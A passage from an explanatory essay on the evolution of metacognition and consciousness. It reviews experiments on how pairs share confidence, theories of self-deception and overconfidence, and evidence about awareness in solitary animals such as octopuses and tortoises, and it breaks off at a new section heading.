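In the first experiment, the 15 pairs, whose members had fairly similar ability, were more sensitive than their better members. This was surprising, because earlier research had mostly found that groups rarely outperform their best member. In another experiment, the partners in 14 pairs could tell each other only which display they had chosen. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide for both. These pairs did no better than their better members, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial. Eleven other pairs, who could talk freely but never learned the correct answer, still outperformed their better members.

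So conversation helped and feedback wasn't necessary. But the silent pairs couldn't discuss anything, including what they had seen, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing confidence was what mattered. Shea and colleagues suggest a more specific test: stop some people from expressing confidence but let them describe the task, and stop others from describing the task but let them express confidence. They predict that preventing people from expressing confidence would do more harm. Bahrami and colleagues relied instead on comparing their results with mathematical models.

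### Adding two people's confidence

They considered four things partners might do and worked out the highest sensitivity a pair could reach in each case. Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the partners' individual sensitivities. The last two columns show the results for a pair with sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.8, and for a pair with sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.3.

| What the partners do | Pair's sensitivity | 1.0 and 0.8 | 1.0 and 0.3 |
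|---|---|---|---|
| Share only their choices and toss a coin when they disagree | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Learn from feedback who is better and follow that person | the larger of *s*₁ and *s*₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share their confidence | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Share what they saw and, separately, how reliable it is | √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

In the third model, a person's confidence depends on the strength of the evidence divided by the noise in their own vision. Suppose the odd patch differs from the others by an amount *c*. Measured against her own noise, a woman's evidence averages *s*₁ × *c* and typically errs by about 1. Her partner's averages *s*₂ × *c*, also with a typical error of 1. If they add their evidence, the total averages (*s*₁ + *s*₂) × *c*. Their errors are independent and sometimes cancel, so the total typically errs by √2 rather than 2. Dividing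 the average by the error gives the pair's sensitivity:

*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

The pair does better than its stronger member when this is larger than the stronger member's own sensitivity. If the stronger has a sensitivity of 1 and the weaker *w*, the condition is

(1 + *w*)/√2 > 1, so *w* > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

A partner with 80% of the stronger person's sensitivity raises the pair's sensitivity to 1.27 times that of the stronger person. A partner with 30% lowers it to 0.92 times, so the stronger person would do better alone.

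The loss occurs because the pair takes "fairly sure" to mean the same thing from both people, though more of the weaker partner's certainty comes from noise. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains that people seem to communicate their evidence and its reliability as a single ratio, which the listener can't separate. A man who says he is fairly sure may have good eyes and a faint target, or poor eyes and an obvious one. If he could convey how good his eyes are and how clear the target is separately, even the second pair in the table would do slightly better than its stronger member.

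Bahrami and colleagues tested this prediction by secretly adding visual noise to the displays of 11 pairs. Noise was assigned at random on each trial to both partners, one, or neither. Pairs outperformed their better member when both or neither had noise, but not when only one did. When the weaker partner had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than the stronger partner alone. These results matched the confidence model and contradicted the model in which partners share everything.

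Bahrami and colleagues couldn't rule out that partners shared both kinds of information but used it badly. The secret noise also changed from trial to trial, so partners couldn't learn whose opinion to discount. Outside a laboratory, a woman who hunts with her short-sighted brother for years should learn that he judges tracks poorly.

### When partners are unequal

People seem to be bad at acting on such knowledge. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) found in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* that partners in Denmark, Iran and China gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight whatever their abilities, even when the researchers told them about the difference in ability or paid them for joint accuracy. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that treating everyone as equal may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for hard decisions. If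 so, the habit could benefit a group that has to stay together, even though it makes particular decisions worse.

In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, some pairs gained nothing from working together when each person first decided privately, but did better when they decided together from the start. So the private choices that these experiments usually require may cause part of the loss.

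Partners also tend to become equally confident. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which each partner saw the other's answer and confidence rating, and the computer chose the more confident answer. Over time, the ratings became more alike. This helps if one partner always sounds sure without being more accurate, because that person would otherwise win most disagreements. But if one partner really is better, equal ratings hide the difference, and the pair gains less.

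Someone who reports more confidence after hearing her partner may not feel more confident. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* treated information seeking as a sign of private confidence. Without feedback, participants matched their partners' ratings and changed how much information they sought, which suggests that their own confidence had changed. When they had feedback and had to follow a rule for making joint decisions, they matched the ratings but sought as much information as before. They seem to have adjusted their reports to suit their partners, which made the reports a poor guide to their own monitoring.

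Blanchard and colleagues had 105 pairs answer general knowledge questions. The pairs improved most when they could talk, but those whose confidence became more alike in conversation didn't improve more than the others. Matching confidence predicted better answers only when partners saw each other's responses and ratings without talking. Conversation also lets people ask for reasons. A woman who is fairly sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia may change her mind when her partner remembers a school trip to parliament in Canberra, however unsure he sounds.

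In two earlier studies of this kind, working together made people more confident without making them more accurate. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that confidence may have been a poor guide to accuracy on those questions. In other experiments they cite, partners relied on each other's confidence even when it was misleading, and in those cases did worse than they would have alone.

Attempts to repeat the original finding have had mixed results. In *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, pairs in two age groups were on average 1.13 and 1.25 times as sensitive as their better members. Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues (2025), in *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences*, had 20 pairs tell smells apart and identify them. The pairs did better than the average of their members but no better than the better member, a preregistered comparison.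 The researchers also predicted that pairs with similar abilities would gain more. They tested this four ways, using two tasks and ability scores from two days, and found a statistically significant relationship in two of the four. They emphasise the success of similar pairs, but the results only partly support the original finding, because the study had only 20 pairs and two of the four tests were not significant.

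### Learning to read one's own confidence

The experiments assume that a person already knows how sure she is and only has to say so. In *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, Frith (2012) argues that people have very limited access to the processes behind their own behaviour, and that discussing their reasons with others helps make up for this. In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang, Shea, Frith and colleagues (2020) go further and argue that people learn from others how to recognise and interpret their own confidence, as well as how to express it.

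To use confidence, a person has to tell it apart from other feelings. A walker who is frightened of bears should not mistake her fear for uncertainty about whether she has seen one. People do make such errors, since briefly seeing a disgusted face slightly changes how confident they are about an unrelated task. Heyes and colleagues suggest that games help children make the distinction. In peek-a-boo, an infant is alternately certain and uncertain about where the adult's face is, and hears different words in each state.

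A feeling can also mean different things in different situations. When something is easy to process, people often take it to be familiar or true. In one experiment on recognizing faces, participants were less accurate but more confident when the photographs were brighter. But people who repeatedly find that false statements are easier to read than true ones start to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Teachers give the same lesson in words when they warn children that an obvious answer in a multiple-choice test may be a trap.

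Finally, partners have to agree on what their words for confidence mean. If a man says "sure" when he has an 85% chance of being right, and his wife says it when she has a 75% chance, they will give some of each other's opinions the wrong weight. In laboratory experiments, pairs quickly develop a common way of expressing confidence, and the pairs that do this better make more accurate decisions.

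Heyes and colleagues call this cultural learning, because what the learner acquires resembles and depends on what the teacher knows. They cite studies in which training schoolchildren to question themselves as they read improved their learning and their sense of what they understood. In another study, giving adults feedback on their confidence in a visual task also made their confidence in a memory task more accurate, so they had learned something more general than how to do the visual task.

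These results show that teaching can improve metacognition, but not that people acquire the basic ability by being taught, since training can also improve an inherited ability. Heyes and colleagues accept that infants may inherit a capacity for automatic self-monitoring, but argue that the kind people can report develops from it mainly through learning from others.

Evidence from different cultures is also incomplete. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. But a student can be more confident about everything without being better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones. Heyes and colleagues knew of no research comparing this ability across cultures. Twin studies had found a genetic contribution to overall confidence, but nobody had used twins to find out how far people inherit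 the ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

They also distinguish cultural learning from cultural selection, in which useful ways of thinking spread because more people copy them. They have less evidence for cultural selection, which is the stronger claim. Heyes has argued that mindreading has a similar cultural origin, but the evidence on that question is separate.

### Was sharing the original function?

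Shea and colleagues accept that genetic selection, cultural selection or both may have produced reportable metacognition. If the selection was genetic, they expect the ability to emerge early, without instruction, and to vary little between cultures. Its slow development into adolescence and its response to teaching suggest that culture played a large part. The ability could still have spread because it let people share confidence, but it would have spread through teaching, whereas step 2 of Graziano's argument is about natural selection.

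The pair experiments show that sharing confidence is useful now, but not how the ability began, just as the use of feathers in flight doesn't show how feathers began. Better evidence would be a feature that helps people share their confidence but would be of little use to someone alone. The ability to put confidence into words seems to fit, but it presumably needed no selection of its own, since people who could talk about whatever was on their minds could also talk about their doubts.

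Reportable metacognition is also useful in private. Heyes and colleagues mention that it helps people decide how long to study, notice lapses of attention and make notes. Shea and colleagues think such uses came later, because automatic monitoring already met the individual's needs. Automatic monitoring may be enough to make someone slow down after a typing error, but that is less plausible for planning. If a man crossing a desert alone suspects that he will forget where he buried his water, he can pile stones over the spot, and his doubt might save his life even though he tells nobody.

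People can also share confidence without reporting it. Heyes and colleagues note that people automatically reveal how sure they are through their posture, voice and speed of movement, and that others automatically interpret these signs. The more hesitant of two hunters could therefore follow the other. Words are more useful for teaching, or when a companion is out of sight, but having to pass confidence between brains doesn't by itself explain why people need to be conscious of it.

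Research on other animals could help test the hypothesis. Shea and colleagues propose training an animal to bet high when it is likely to be right, then reversing the rule so that high bets are rewarded when it is likely to be wrong. They think an animal with the reportable kind of metacognition should be able to learn this. If many animals could, the ability would probably be older than human cooperation. If none could, that would fit the hypothesis, but it would fit equally well with the view that the ability came with language.

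Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their hypothesis is limited. At present, it seems at least as likely that people found they could use self-monitoring to share confidence, and got better at this by teaching one another, as that self-monitoring evolved for that purpose.

Even as a present use of self-monitoring, sharing confidence depends on honesty. The partners in the experiments wanted the same result and had nothing to gain by misleading each other. Outside the laboratory, some people learn to sound sure, and Heyes and colleagues cite drama schools and debating societies as places that teach this. When listeners give more weight to confident speakers, people who overstate their certainty can get their way more often than they should, and some theorists think selection favoured overconfidence for this reason.

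## Self-knowledge and self-deception as tools of competition

People who are haggling, courting or applying for the same job gain by reading others well while being hard to read themselves. Several theorists think this advantage shaped how people represent themselves. Their theories cover which beliefs and motives a person can consciously consider and report, but don't explain the felt side of experience.

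### Manipulation and mindreading

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the competitive half of Humphrey's 1976 argument under the name Machiavellian intelligence. They proposed that primates became clever largely by outmanoeuvring one another, often with the help of allies. In one of their examples, a young male baboon in the wild watched an adult female dig up a corm, a swollen underground stem that is hard to pull out of dry soil. He looked around and screamed. His mother, who ranked above the other female, chased her away, and he ate the corm. He may have wanted his mother to believe that the female had attacked him. Or he may only have learned that screaming near a low-ranking animal sometimes got him its food, which would require no idea of what his mother believed.

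The zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs explained why such contests escalate. They argued that animals signal mostly to manipulate others, and that others respond by getting better at mindreading, or predicting an animal's behaviour from small clues. For example, a dog has to draw back its lips before it bites, so a rival that notices the lips move can escape in time. But once rivals do this, a dog can drive them off by baring its teeth without intending to bite. Rivals then gain by telling real threats from bluffs, and dogs gain by bluffing more convincingly.

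### Why a liar might be better off believing the lie

Robert Trivers applied this reasoning to the deceiver's own mind. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* traces the idea to his 1976 foreword to Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Trivers later worked it out in detail in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*.

Suppose a man is selling a boat that he knows leaks in rough water. He could profit by deceiving the buyer, but buyers get angry when they catch a liar, so he has reason to be nervous. If he tries to hide his nerves, he may seem stiff and rehearsed. He also has to suppress the truth while keeping his story consistent, which takes mental effort and may slow his answers. A later chapter by Trivers, *Deceit and Self-Deception*, identifies this mental effort as apparently the most important clue to deception between strangers. A seller who has convinced himself that the boat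 is sound shows none of these signs. So if people who deceived themselves were better at deceiving others, selection may have favoured the capacity for self-deception.

Trivers proposes that the mind keeps true information but tends to store it unconsciously, while the conscious mind, which other people see first, holds the false version. He calls the conscious mind, in part, "a social front". He doubts that a solitary animal would gain much by misrepresenting the world to itself, except perhaps through optimism about the future. If he is right, this feature of the human self-model has a social origin, as step 2 requires, but a competitive one.

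Trivers's main evidence that people can register something and sincerely deny it comes from an experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim. Participants listened to recordings of voices, and their skin responded more strongly to their own voice than to others'. Some denied that a recording was of them even though their skin had responded to it. Participants made to feel bad about themselves denied their own voices, while those made to feel better claimed voices that weren't theirs. This suggests that the denial is motivated, but not that it helps anyone deceive another person. Trivers suggested using lie detectors to test whether it does.

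von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, extended the theory. They argued that believing one's own lie saves the effort of lying, and that victims may punish a deceiver less if they think he was sincere. Self-deception also lets people show more confidence than they have earned, which brings many social advantages.

They also tried to explain how one mind can be both deceiver and deceived. They proposed that mental processes can operate separately, so that a person's conscious memories and attitudes differ from his unconscious ones. The seller might sincerely tell buyers that the boat is sound, yet find reasons to stay ashore in strong wind because he unconsciously doubts it.

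### Do people deceive themselves before they persuade others?

Von Hippel and Trivers conceded in 2011 that nobody had yet done the key test, as van der Weele and Schwardmann recall in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, had 288 people take a short intelligence test in groups of four. They told half the participants that they could later win €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates.

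Since two of every four people rank in the top two, accurate estimates would average 50%. People who knew nothing about the later meetings averaged 57.8%, and those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%. This difference was small and lost statistical significance at the usual 5% level when the researchers left out one very pessimistic person. In a second experiment, with 400 people, the difference was 6.4 percentage points and clearly significant.

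The researchers then tested whether higher confidence made people more persuasive. They showed each would-be persuader a coloured ball that gave correct news about his result three times out of four, so some people became more or less confident by chance. Each then told an interviewer how likely he was to be in the top two and said nothing else. Interviewers could earn money by judging correctly. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.32 points, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.57. Private confidence still had an effect after the researchers controlled for the number each person stated, so interviewers were apparently also responding to his face, voice or manner.

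This supports Trivers's claim that sincere confidence persuades, but it is weaker evidence that liars give themselves away through strain. The researchers tested the second claim by training some interviewers to spot lies. By chance, nearly all the persuaders in those sessions had received correct news, so honest and mistaken confidence were hard to tell apart.

*Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) examined how people come to believe what they need to. According to Scientific American, 306 people online wrote about a fictional man called Mark, with a bonus for being persuasive. The researchers asked some to make him likable, some to make him unlikable, and the rest to give their honest impression. Before writing, participants watched videos of Mark and could stop after any video. Some saw him return a wallet early on and punch a friend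 later, while others saw his bad behaviour first. Those who had to make him likable stopped sooner if the good videos came first. They then had a higher opinion of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing.

Mark's defenders were not necessarily hiding anything from themselves, because someone who stops watching before the punch never learns about it, even unconsciously. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) tested self-deception more directly by studying what people believed about their own performance. Participants who expected to persuade others overestimated how well they had done, looked for information in ways likely to bring good news, and became more persuasive as their confidence grew.

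### Knowing one's confidence and misreporting it

People can also exaggerate knowingly, and then an accurate self-model is useful. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017), two advisers competed for a client who was looking for a coin in one of two urns. Before each round, the client chose which adviser to follow. Both advisers then glimpsed a grid of black and white squares whose proportions showed how likely each urn was to hold the coin. Each adviser recommended an urn and said how sure they were.

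In three groups, totalling about 120 people, a computer played the client and the rival adviser. Participants claimed more confidence than the squares justified, and exaggerated more when the client was ignoring them. They were most overconfident when they had been doing better than the rival but the client had chosen the rival anyway. About a third did the opposite, becoming more confident when chosen. The main result held in a fourth experiment, in which 32 advisers competed for 16 human clients.

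Hertz and colleagues measured only what advisers said, so some may have come to believe their own exaggerations. But an adviser could give the same advice by estimating the odds correctly and then overstating them. The self-monitoring that lets two hunters share their doubts would let her do this too. Part of the right temporoparietal junction, the region that Graziano's team linked to attributing awareness, was more active in advisers when the client ignored them. The region is large, so his team may have studied a different part of it, but the finding suggests that people use brain areas involved in understanding others when they compete for influence.

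### When overconfidence beats accuracy

Overconfidence could evolve even if nobody noticed it. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals who both want something of value *r*, such as a carcass. Each decides whether to claim it. If both do, they fight, and each suffers harm *c*. The table shows what one of them gets.

| | The rival claims | The rival doesn't claim |
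|---|---|---|
| **You claim** | *r* − *c* if you are stronger, −*c* if you are weaker | *r* |
| **You don't claim** | 0 | 0 |

Two animals compete for a carcass, and each claims it if it thinks it is the stronger. In the simpler version of the model, each misjudges its rival's strength by a fixed amount, too high half the time and too low half the time. An animal that judges its own strength accurately will therefore sometimes walk away from a carcass it would have won.

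Now imagine a population in which everyone overrates their own strength by exactly the amount they can misjudge a rival's. The stronger animal in any pair always claims, and one slightly weaker claims half the time. An animal with a little less confidence than the rest would sometimes fail to claim against a rival slightly weaker than itself. That would cost it *r* − *c*/2 on average, because such rivals claim, and so fight, only half the time. It would also avoid some losing fights with stronger rivals and save *c* each time. If the errors are small, these two situations are about equally common, so the less confident animal does worse overall when

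*r* − *c*/2 > *c*, which means *r*/*c* > 3/2

If the carcass is worth 100 and a fight costs 50, for example, the less confident animal loses 75 for every 50 it saves. Johnson and Fowler find that only overconfidence is stable when *r*/*c*, the value of the resource divided by the cost of a fight, is above 3/2. Between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident and underconfident animals can coexist, and accurate ones can last only if errors are small. Below 1/3, underconfidence does best. In a more realistic version of the model, where the size of the errors varies, overconfidence does best when *r*/*c* is above about 0.7, and underconfidence does best below that. The best bias grows as rivals become harder to judge.

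The model doesn't directly support Trivers's theory, because rivals can't see how confident an animal is and nobody deceives anyone else. It also doesn't show that selection favoured false beliefs, since an animal that knew its own strength but was willing to challenge slightly stronger rivals would behave in exactly the same way. The model explains when boldness is an advantage, and Johnson and Fowler apply it to banks and armies as well as animals, so it does little to explain why anyone is aware of being bold.

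### The self as a press officer

The psychologist Robert Kurzban compares the conscious self to a government's press officer, who explains other people's decisions and presents them in the best light. A press officer may do this better if ministers keep some facts from him, because he can then deny them sincerely. On this view, the part of the mind that talks often doesn't make the decisions, and it explains a person's motives with an audience in mind.

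Trivers describes deceiving himself in his own life. He sometimes wants to visit a place but can't justify the expense, so he eagerly agrees to go somewhere near it. He doesn't think of the first place until he arrives, when it is only a short trip away. If anyone had asked earlier, he could have said truthfully that he wasn't thinking of it. He also found that he had been pocketing other people's pens and lighters for at least 40 years without noticing, and once took a school principal's keys. He thinks not noticing makes him seem more convincingly innocent. But he also pockets his own chalk while lecturing, so he may just be absent-minded.

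The press officer picture is compatible with awareness affecting behaviour to some degree. A man who tells his friends that he is generous may have to buy them dinner to keep his reputation, so an excuse or a boast can affect what he does next.

This view of self-deception is harder to reconcile with Humphrey's inner eye, which works only if people see their own minds fairly accurately. If Tom's pride led him to blame the borrowed knife for his outburst, he would misread Daniel when using his own mind as a guide. So a flattering self-model may help people impress others but make them worse at reading rivals, unless they can use an accurate one without admitting it to themselves.

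### Bias, comfort and the cost of being wrong

Some critics think the evidence shows only ordinary bias. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe an influential view that what people call self-deception is just judgement distorted by motives, with no part of the mind deceiving another. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier made a similar point to Scientific American. This view fits the people who stopped watching Mark's videos early, but it doesn't refute the claim about evolution. Selection could have favoured biased thinking because it makes people persuasive.

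Another explanation is that people think well of themselves because it feels good or protects them from bad news. In the intelligence test experiment, participants who expected no audience overrated themselves by 7.8 points, and those who expected one did so by only 4.2 points more. Comfort might therefore explain most of the overconfidence, though people who spend their lives trying to impress others may overrate themselves out of habit, even without an audience. In a study of almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys, which von Hippel helped to run, boys who overrated their intelligence or athletic ability did not have better mental health or perform better over two years. Those who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not.

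McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, object that von Hippel and Trivers ignore whether self-deceivers are believable. They point out that people often don't quite believe their own self-deceptive claims, which can sound ritualistic. They suggest that such claims are partly signals to oneself. A man who keeps announcing that he is over his divorce may be trying to convince himself, and his friends may not believe him.

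Van Leeuwen, in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception*, argues that false beliefs would usually do the believer more harm than good. Suppose an early human wants to keep some food by the river for himself and tells a companion that there is none. If he believes his own lie, he goes hungry, whereas telling the truth would have got him a share. Trivers could reply that the man's unconscious mind still knows about the food and might lead him to the river on some pretext. But that reply requires a mind that keeps the truth out of his speech while still letting it guide his actions. Van Leeuwen doubts that self-deception is so well targeted, because people often lie without it and deceive themselves when they have nobody to fool. In one study he cites, students predicted the future of their own romances less accurately than their roommates and parents did. He thinks self-deception is a by-product of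 other features of the mind. The study supports him less clearly than he suggests, however, because the person a lover most needs to convince is the partner, not the roommate.

Audiences can also learn whom to trust. Hertz and colleagues started from a mathematical model in which clients stop trusting advisers who are very sure and turn out to be wrong. In that model, an adviser should exaggerate her confidence to win a client and become more cautious once she has one, and most participants did roughly this. The interviewers in the intelligence test experiment couldn't learn this way because they met each person once and judged him before finding out his score. Mercier thinks overconfidence may backfire in the long run. The schoolboy study is some evidence against this, since classmates had two years to see how well the boys really played. But the study didn't change anyone's confidence,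 so some other quality, such as boldness, may have made the boys both overconfident and popular.

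## Solitary animals and accounts that need no society

Trivers's boat seller needs a buyer and Tomasello's hunter needs a partner, but an octopus has to find crabs, avoid eels and get back to its den alone. If it feels something while it does this, then feeling is either useful to an animal on its own, inherited from ancestors that lived in groups, or a by-product.

Several theorists think feeling is useful to an animal on its own. They are mostly trying to explain phenomenal consciousness in its simplest forms.

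### Learning, choosing and attending

Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg connect basic consciousness with a powerful kind of learning they call unlimited associative learning. Many simple animals can learn that a touch comes before a shock, but an animal with unlimited associative learning can learn about almost any combination of features, including ones it has never met. For example, a fish might learn that striped snails with a sour smell are good to eat, though plain snails with the same smell made it ill. In their 2025 paper on the goals and functions of consciousness, they add that such an animal can revise what it has learned when conditions change, connect a cue with a result that comes later, and use what it has learned to learn more.

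Jablonka and Ginsburg borrowed their method from Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemist who studied the origin of life. Gánti listed the features that most scientists thought would together be enough for life, then looked for one ability that required all of them. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to produce descendants that vary in an open-ended number of ways. Jablonka and Ginsburg listed eight features that most researchers associate with consciousness, including unified perception, selective attention and a distinction between self and other. They argue that an animal needs all eight for unlimited associative learning. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) describes this learning as a marker of the transition from non-conscious to conscious life.

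Fitch and colleagues summarise this view as holding that consciousness evolved several times and now occurs in all vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives. Jablonka and Ginsburg list eight uses for the kind of learning they treat as a sign of consciousness, and only one explicitly concerns social signals.

Jablonka and Ginsburg's argument depends on the eight features being enough for experience. They admit that no description of behaviour and brain processes fully captures what an animal feels, but think theirs comes as close as biology can. Learning can also happen without awareness. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of their earlier book, cites experiments on whether people can learn to fear things shown to them too briefly to see. Jablonka and Ginsburg agree that simple learning is not a sign of consciousness, but it remains an open question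 whether unlimited learning could also happen without it.

Another account starts with choice. An animal that is hungry, cold and frightened has to decide which problem to deal with first. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure and displeasure give an animal a common scale for comparing needs as different as food and warmth. In one experiment, he and a colleague made thirsty rats go through a tunnel to reach a drink, and varied the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink. The rats drank a little more with each small increase in temperature or sweetness, so regularly that the researchers could predict how much a rat would drink in a combination they hadn't tried.

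*When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) reviews similar results in other animals. Robert Elwood and his colleagues gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Stronger shocks made the crabs more likely to leave, but they tolerated stronger shocks before leaving if the shell was good or if they could smell a predator. Bumblebees put up with an uncomfortably hot feeder if it held much sweeter food than a cool one. They chose before landing, so they must have relied on what they had learned.

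The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, also makes trade-offs. It is more likely to cross a harmful chemical barrier towards the smell of food if the smell is strong, the barrier is weak or the worm hasn't eaten for hours. In some of these decisions, two sensory neurons send signals for and against to a third neuron, which in effect adds them up. Brown and Birch find no sign that the worm represents the food itself or its own condition. They conclude that a trade-off alone is weak evidence of feeling, and that it is better evidence when the animal combines memory and several senses into an overall assessment of something in the world, as hermit crabs do with shells.

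Brown and Birch also consider whether pain helps with such decisions. In an earlier commentary, Brown argued that pain may capture attention and make options harder to compare. A man who stubs his toe on the way to an appointment may have trouble thinking about the appointment. But a feeling that pushes an animal towards one action could help if the animal can't deliberate, because the feeling works fast and responds to more than a reflex does.

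Graziano's theory gives a further use for awareness, since a solitary animal also has to control its own attention.

All these accounts would apply to an animal that never met another of its kind, but no animal lives entirely without other animals. Jablonka and Ginsburg describe an Indonesian octopus that can imitate at least thirteen other animals by changing its colour, texture, shape and movements. It does this mostly to avoid predators, though it also imitates a crab to approach and attack it. Predators with good perception must have driven the evolution of this ability. An octopus could therefore benefit from knowing whether a fish has noticed it, just as Graziano's zebra benefits from knowing whether a lion has seen her foal. Solitary species test only theories that tie awareness to living with companions, such as Andrews and Miller's or Humphrey's.

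### What solitary animals can do

If awareness evolved for social life, a species that has long lived alone should lack it, have lost it, or use it for something else. Researchers can't observe awareness directly in other species, so they look for abilities that might require it or that social theories predict only in social animals.

Octopuses are an important case because their large brains evolved independently of ours. To tell pain from a mere reaction to damage, *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* recommends looking for lasting changes in what an animal wants, such as avoiding the place where it was hurt or working to get a painkiller.

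In one experiment, octopuses could move between chambers with different patterns on the walls. Researchers injected weak acetic acid into one arm of each of eight octopuses, then confined them to the chamber they had first preferred. After one session, they avoided it. Others received a local anaesthetic after the acid and came to prefer the chamber where they got relief. Octopuses given the anaesthetic without the acid didn't develop this preference, so the anaesthetic wasn't attractive in itself. All the octopuses injected with acid groomed the wound, but they stopped when the anaesthetic numbed it.

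Older experiments show that some of this learning depends on the central brain. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes octopuses that researchers had blinded by cutting the optic nerves. They learned to tell two objects apart by touch with a single arm. They got a piece of sardine for accepting one and a mild shock for accepting the other, and within a few trials they pushed the second away. After researchers removed the upper part of the brain, octopuses kept accepting the object that shocked them. They may no longer have felt the shock as bad, or they may have felt it as bad but been unable to remember which object caused it.

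Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, warn that avoidance can come from fear, learning or the way reflexes are organised, as well as from pain. The chamber experiment makes a reflex unlikely, because the octopuses changed where they chose to go after the injection, but it can't exclude an unconscious signal that marks some places as bad. That doubt applies to any animal that can't report its feelings, including rats, whose pain most scientists accept.

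If octopuses feel pain, that counts against Humphrey's theory, since he thinks phenomenal consciousness would make almost no difference to an octopus's survival. A theory that gives a social origin only to access consciousness would be easier to defend, because Cabral-Calderin and colleagues tentatively describe octopuses and their relatives as having a lot of phenomenal consciousness but limited access consciousness.

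Red-footed tortoises live mostly alone in the wild, and their parents don't raise them. In 2010, Anna Wilkinson and her colleagues put food behind a V-shaped fence, so that a tortoise had to walk away from the food to get around the fence. Tortoises that had to work this out for themselves failed, but those that first watched a trained tortoise make the detour succeeded. The experiment involved only about eight animals, and watching another tortoise may simply have drawn their attention to the route. Still, it suggests that an animal can learn from others without belonging to a species that evolved to live with them, perhaps using only general abilities to learn and attend.

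Problem-solving doesn't depend on group life either. In 2016, Sarah Benson-Amram and her colleagues gave 140 zoo animals from 39 carnivore species steel puzzle boxes scaled to their size, with food inside. Species with large brains for their bodies opened the boxes more often, but species that live in larger groups did no better. Bears, which mostly live alone, succeeded in almost 70% of cases. None of the mongooses succeeded, and neither did any of the meerkats, which live in close-knit groups. A bear's paws and strength may have helped, though a measure of dexterity didn't predict success.

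The boxes tested mechanical skill, so the result counts against the idea that group life makes animals cleverer at everything. Humphrey could reply that meerkats are good at managing other meerkats. A bear can pull open a door with or without conscious experience, so neither the tortoise results nor the carnivore results are direct evidence about feeling.

### Can consciousness begin in solitude?

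Axel Cleeremans and his colleagues set a stricter social requirement than most. They think a creature becomes conscious when part of its brain learns to represent what other parts are doing. For phenomenal awareness, they say, this learning needs a brain powerful enough to simulate some of its own workings, systems that keep trying to predict the future, and a social environment rich enough for the creature to build models of itself. They also think that trying to model the hidden states of others like itself plays a special part in producing the creature's experience.

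Sepehrdad Rahimian objects in *Consciousness in Solitude* that a social origin makes consciousness depend on something evolution could have done without. He accepts that social life shapes human experience, but asks what would remain in a simpler brain that lacked the mechanisms for understanding others. If no experience remained, many animals would respond to their surroundings without experiencing anything. If a simpler kind remained, consciousness could have developed gradually.

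He thinks the gradual history is more plausible. A brain could first model itself to help control its behaviour, and model its attention to help use its resources well. An animal that then evolved among others could use both models to understand the others. Rahimian concludes that Graziano's theory is simpler, since an animal with an attention schema is conscious whether or not it has company.

Unless one already accepts that a model of attention is enough for awareness, this argument doesn't count against the claim that awareness requires a social environment. Rahimian says that any system with attention can benefit from such a model, but that doesn't prove that octopuses or tortoises have one. Evolutionary gradualism doesn't decide the matter either, because social life also comes in degrees. A creature could start with simple models of a parent or a rival and gradually become conscious.

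Rahimian also points to mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch when they see someone else touched. He says his account predicts this kind of overlap between models of oneself and of others. Graziano and Kastner's 2011 version of the theory also predicts it, but in that version the machinery for perceiving others came first or at the same time, so the overlap can't show which order is right.

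Cleeremans and his colleagues have said that a moderate version of their theory is compatible with animal consciousness. *The value of consciousness*, which Cleeremans helped write, goes further by tracing experience to a rough signal of good and bad states, which would be useful even to a tortoise that never met another tortoise. An animal could still need some company early in life to develop feelings whose purpose isn't social, but this is hard to believe of octopuses, which grow up without parents.

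Animals raised in isolation offer some evidence about whether awareness depends on society. Andrews and Miller describe how Harry Harlow separated infant monkeys from their mothers for six to twelve months. Those that had only a wire dummy for company developed serious psychological problems. The damage shows how much monkeys need company, but a monkey in distress is presumably feeling something, so isolation seems at most to distort experience rather than prevent it.

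### Were the ancestors of solitary animals social?

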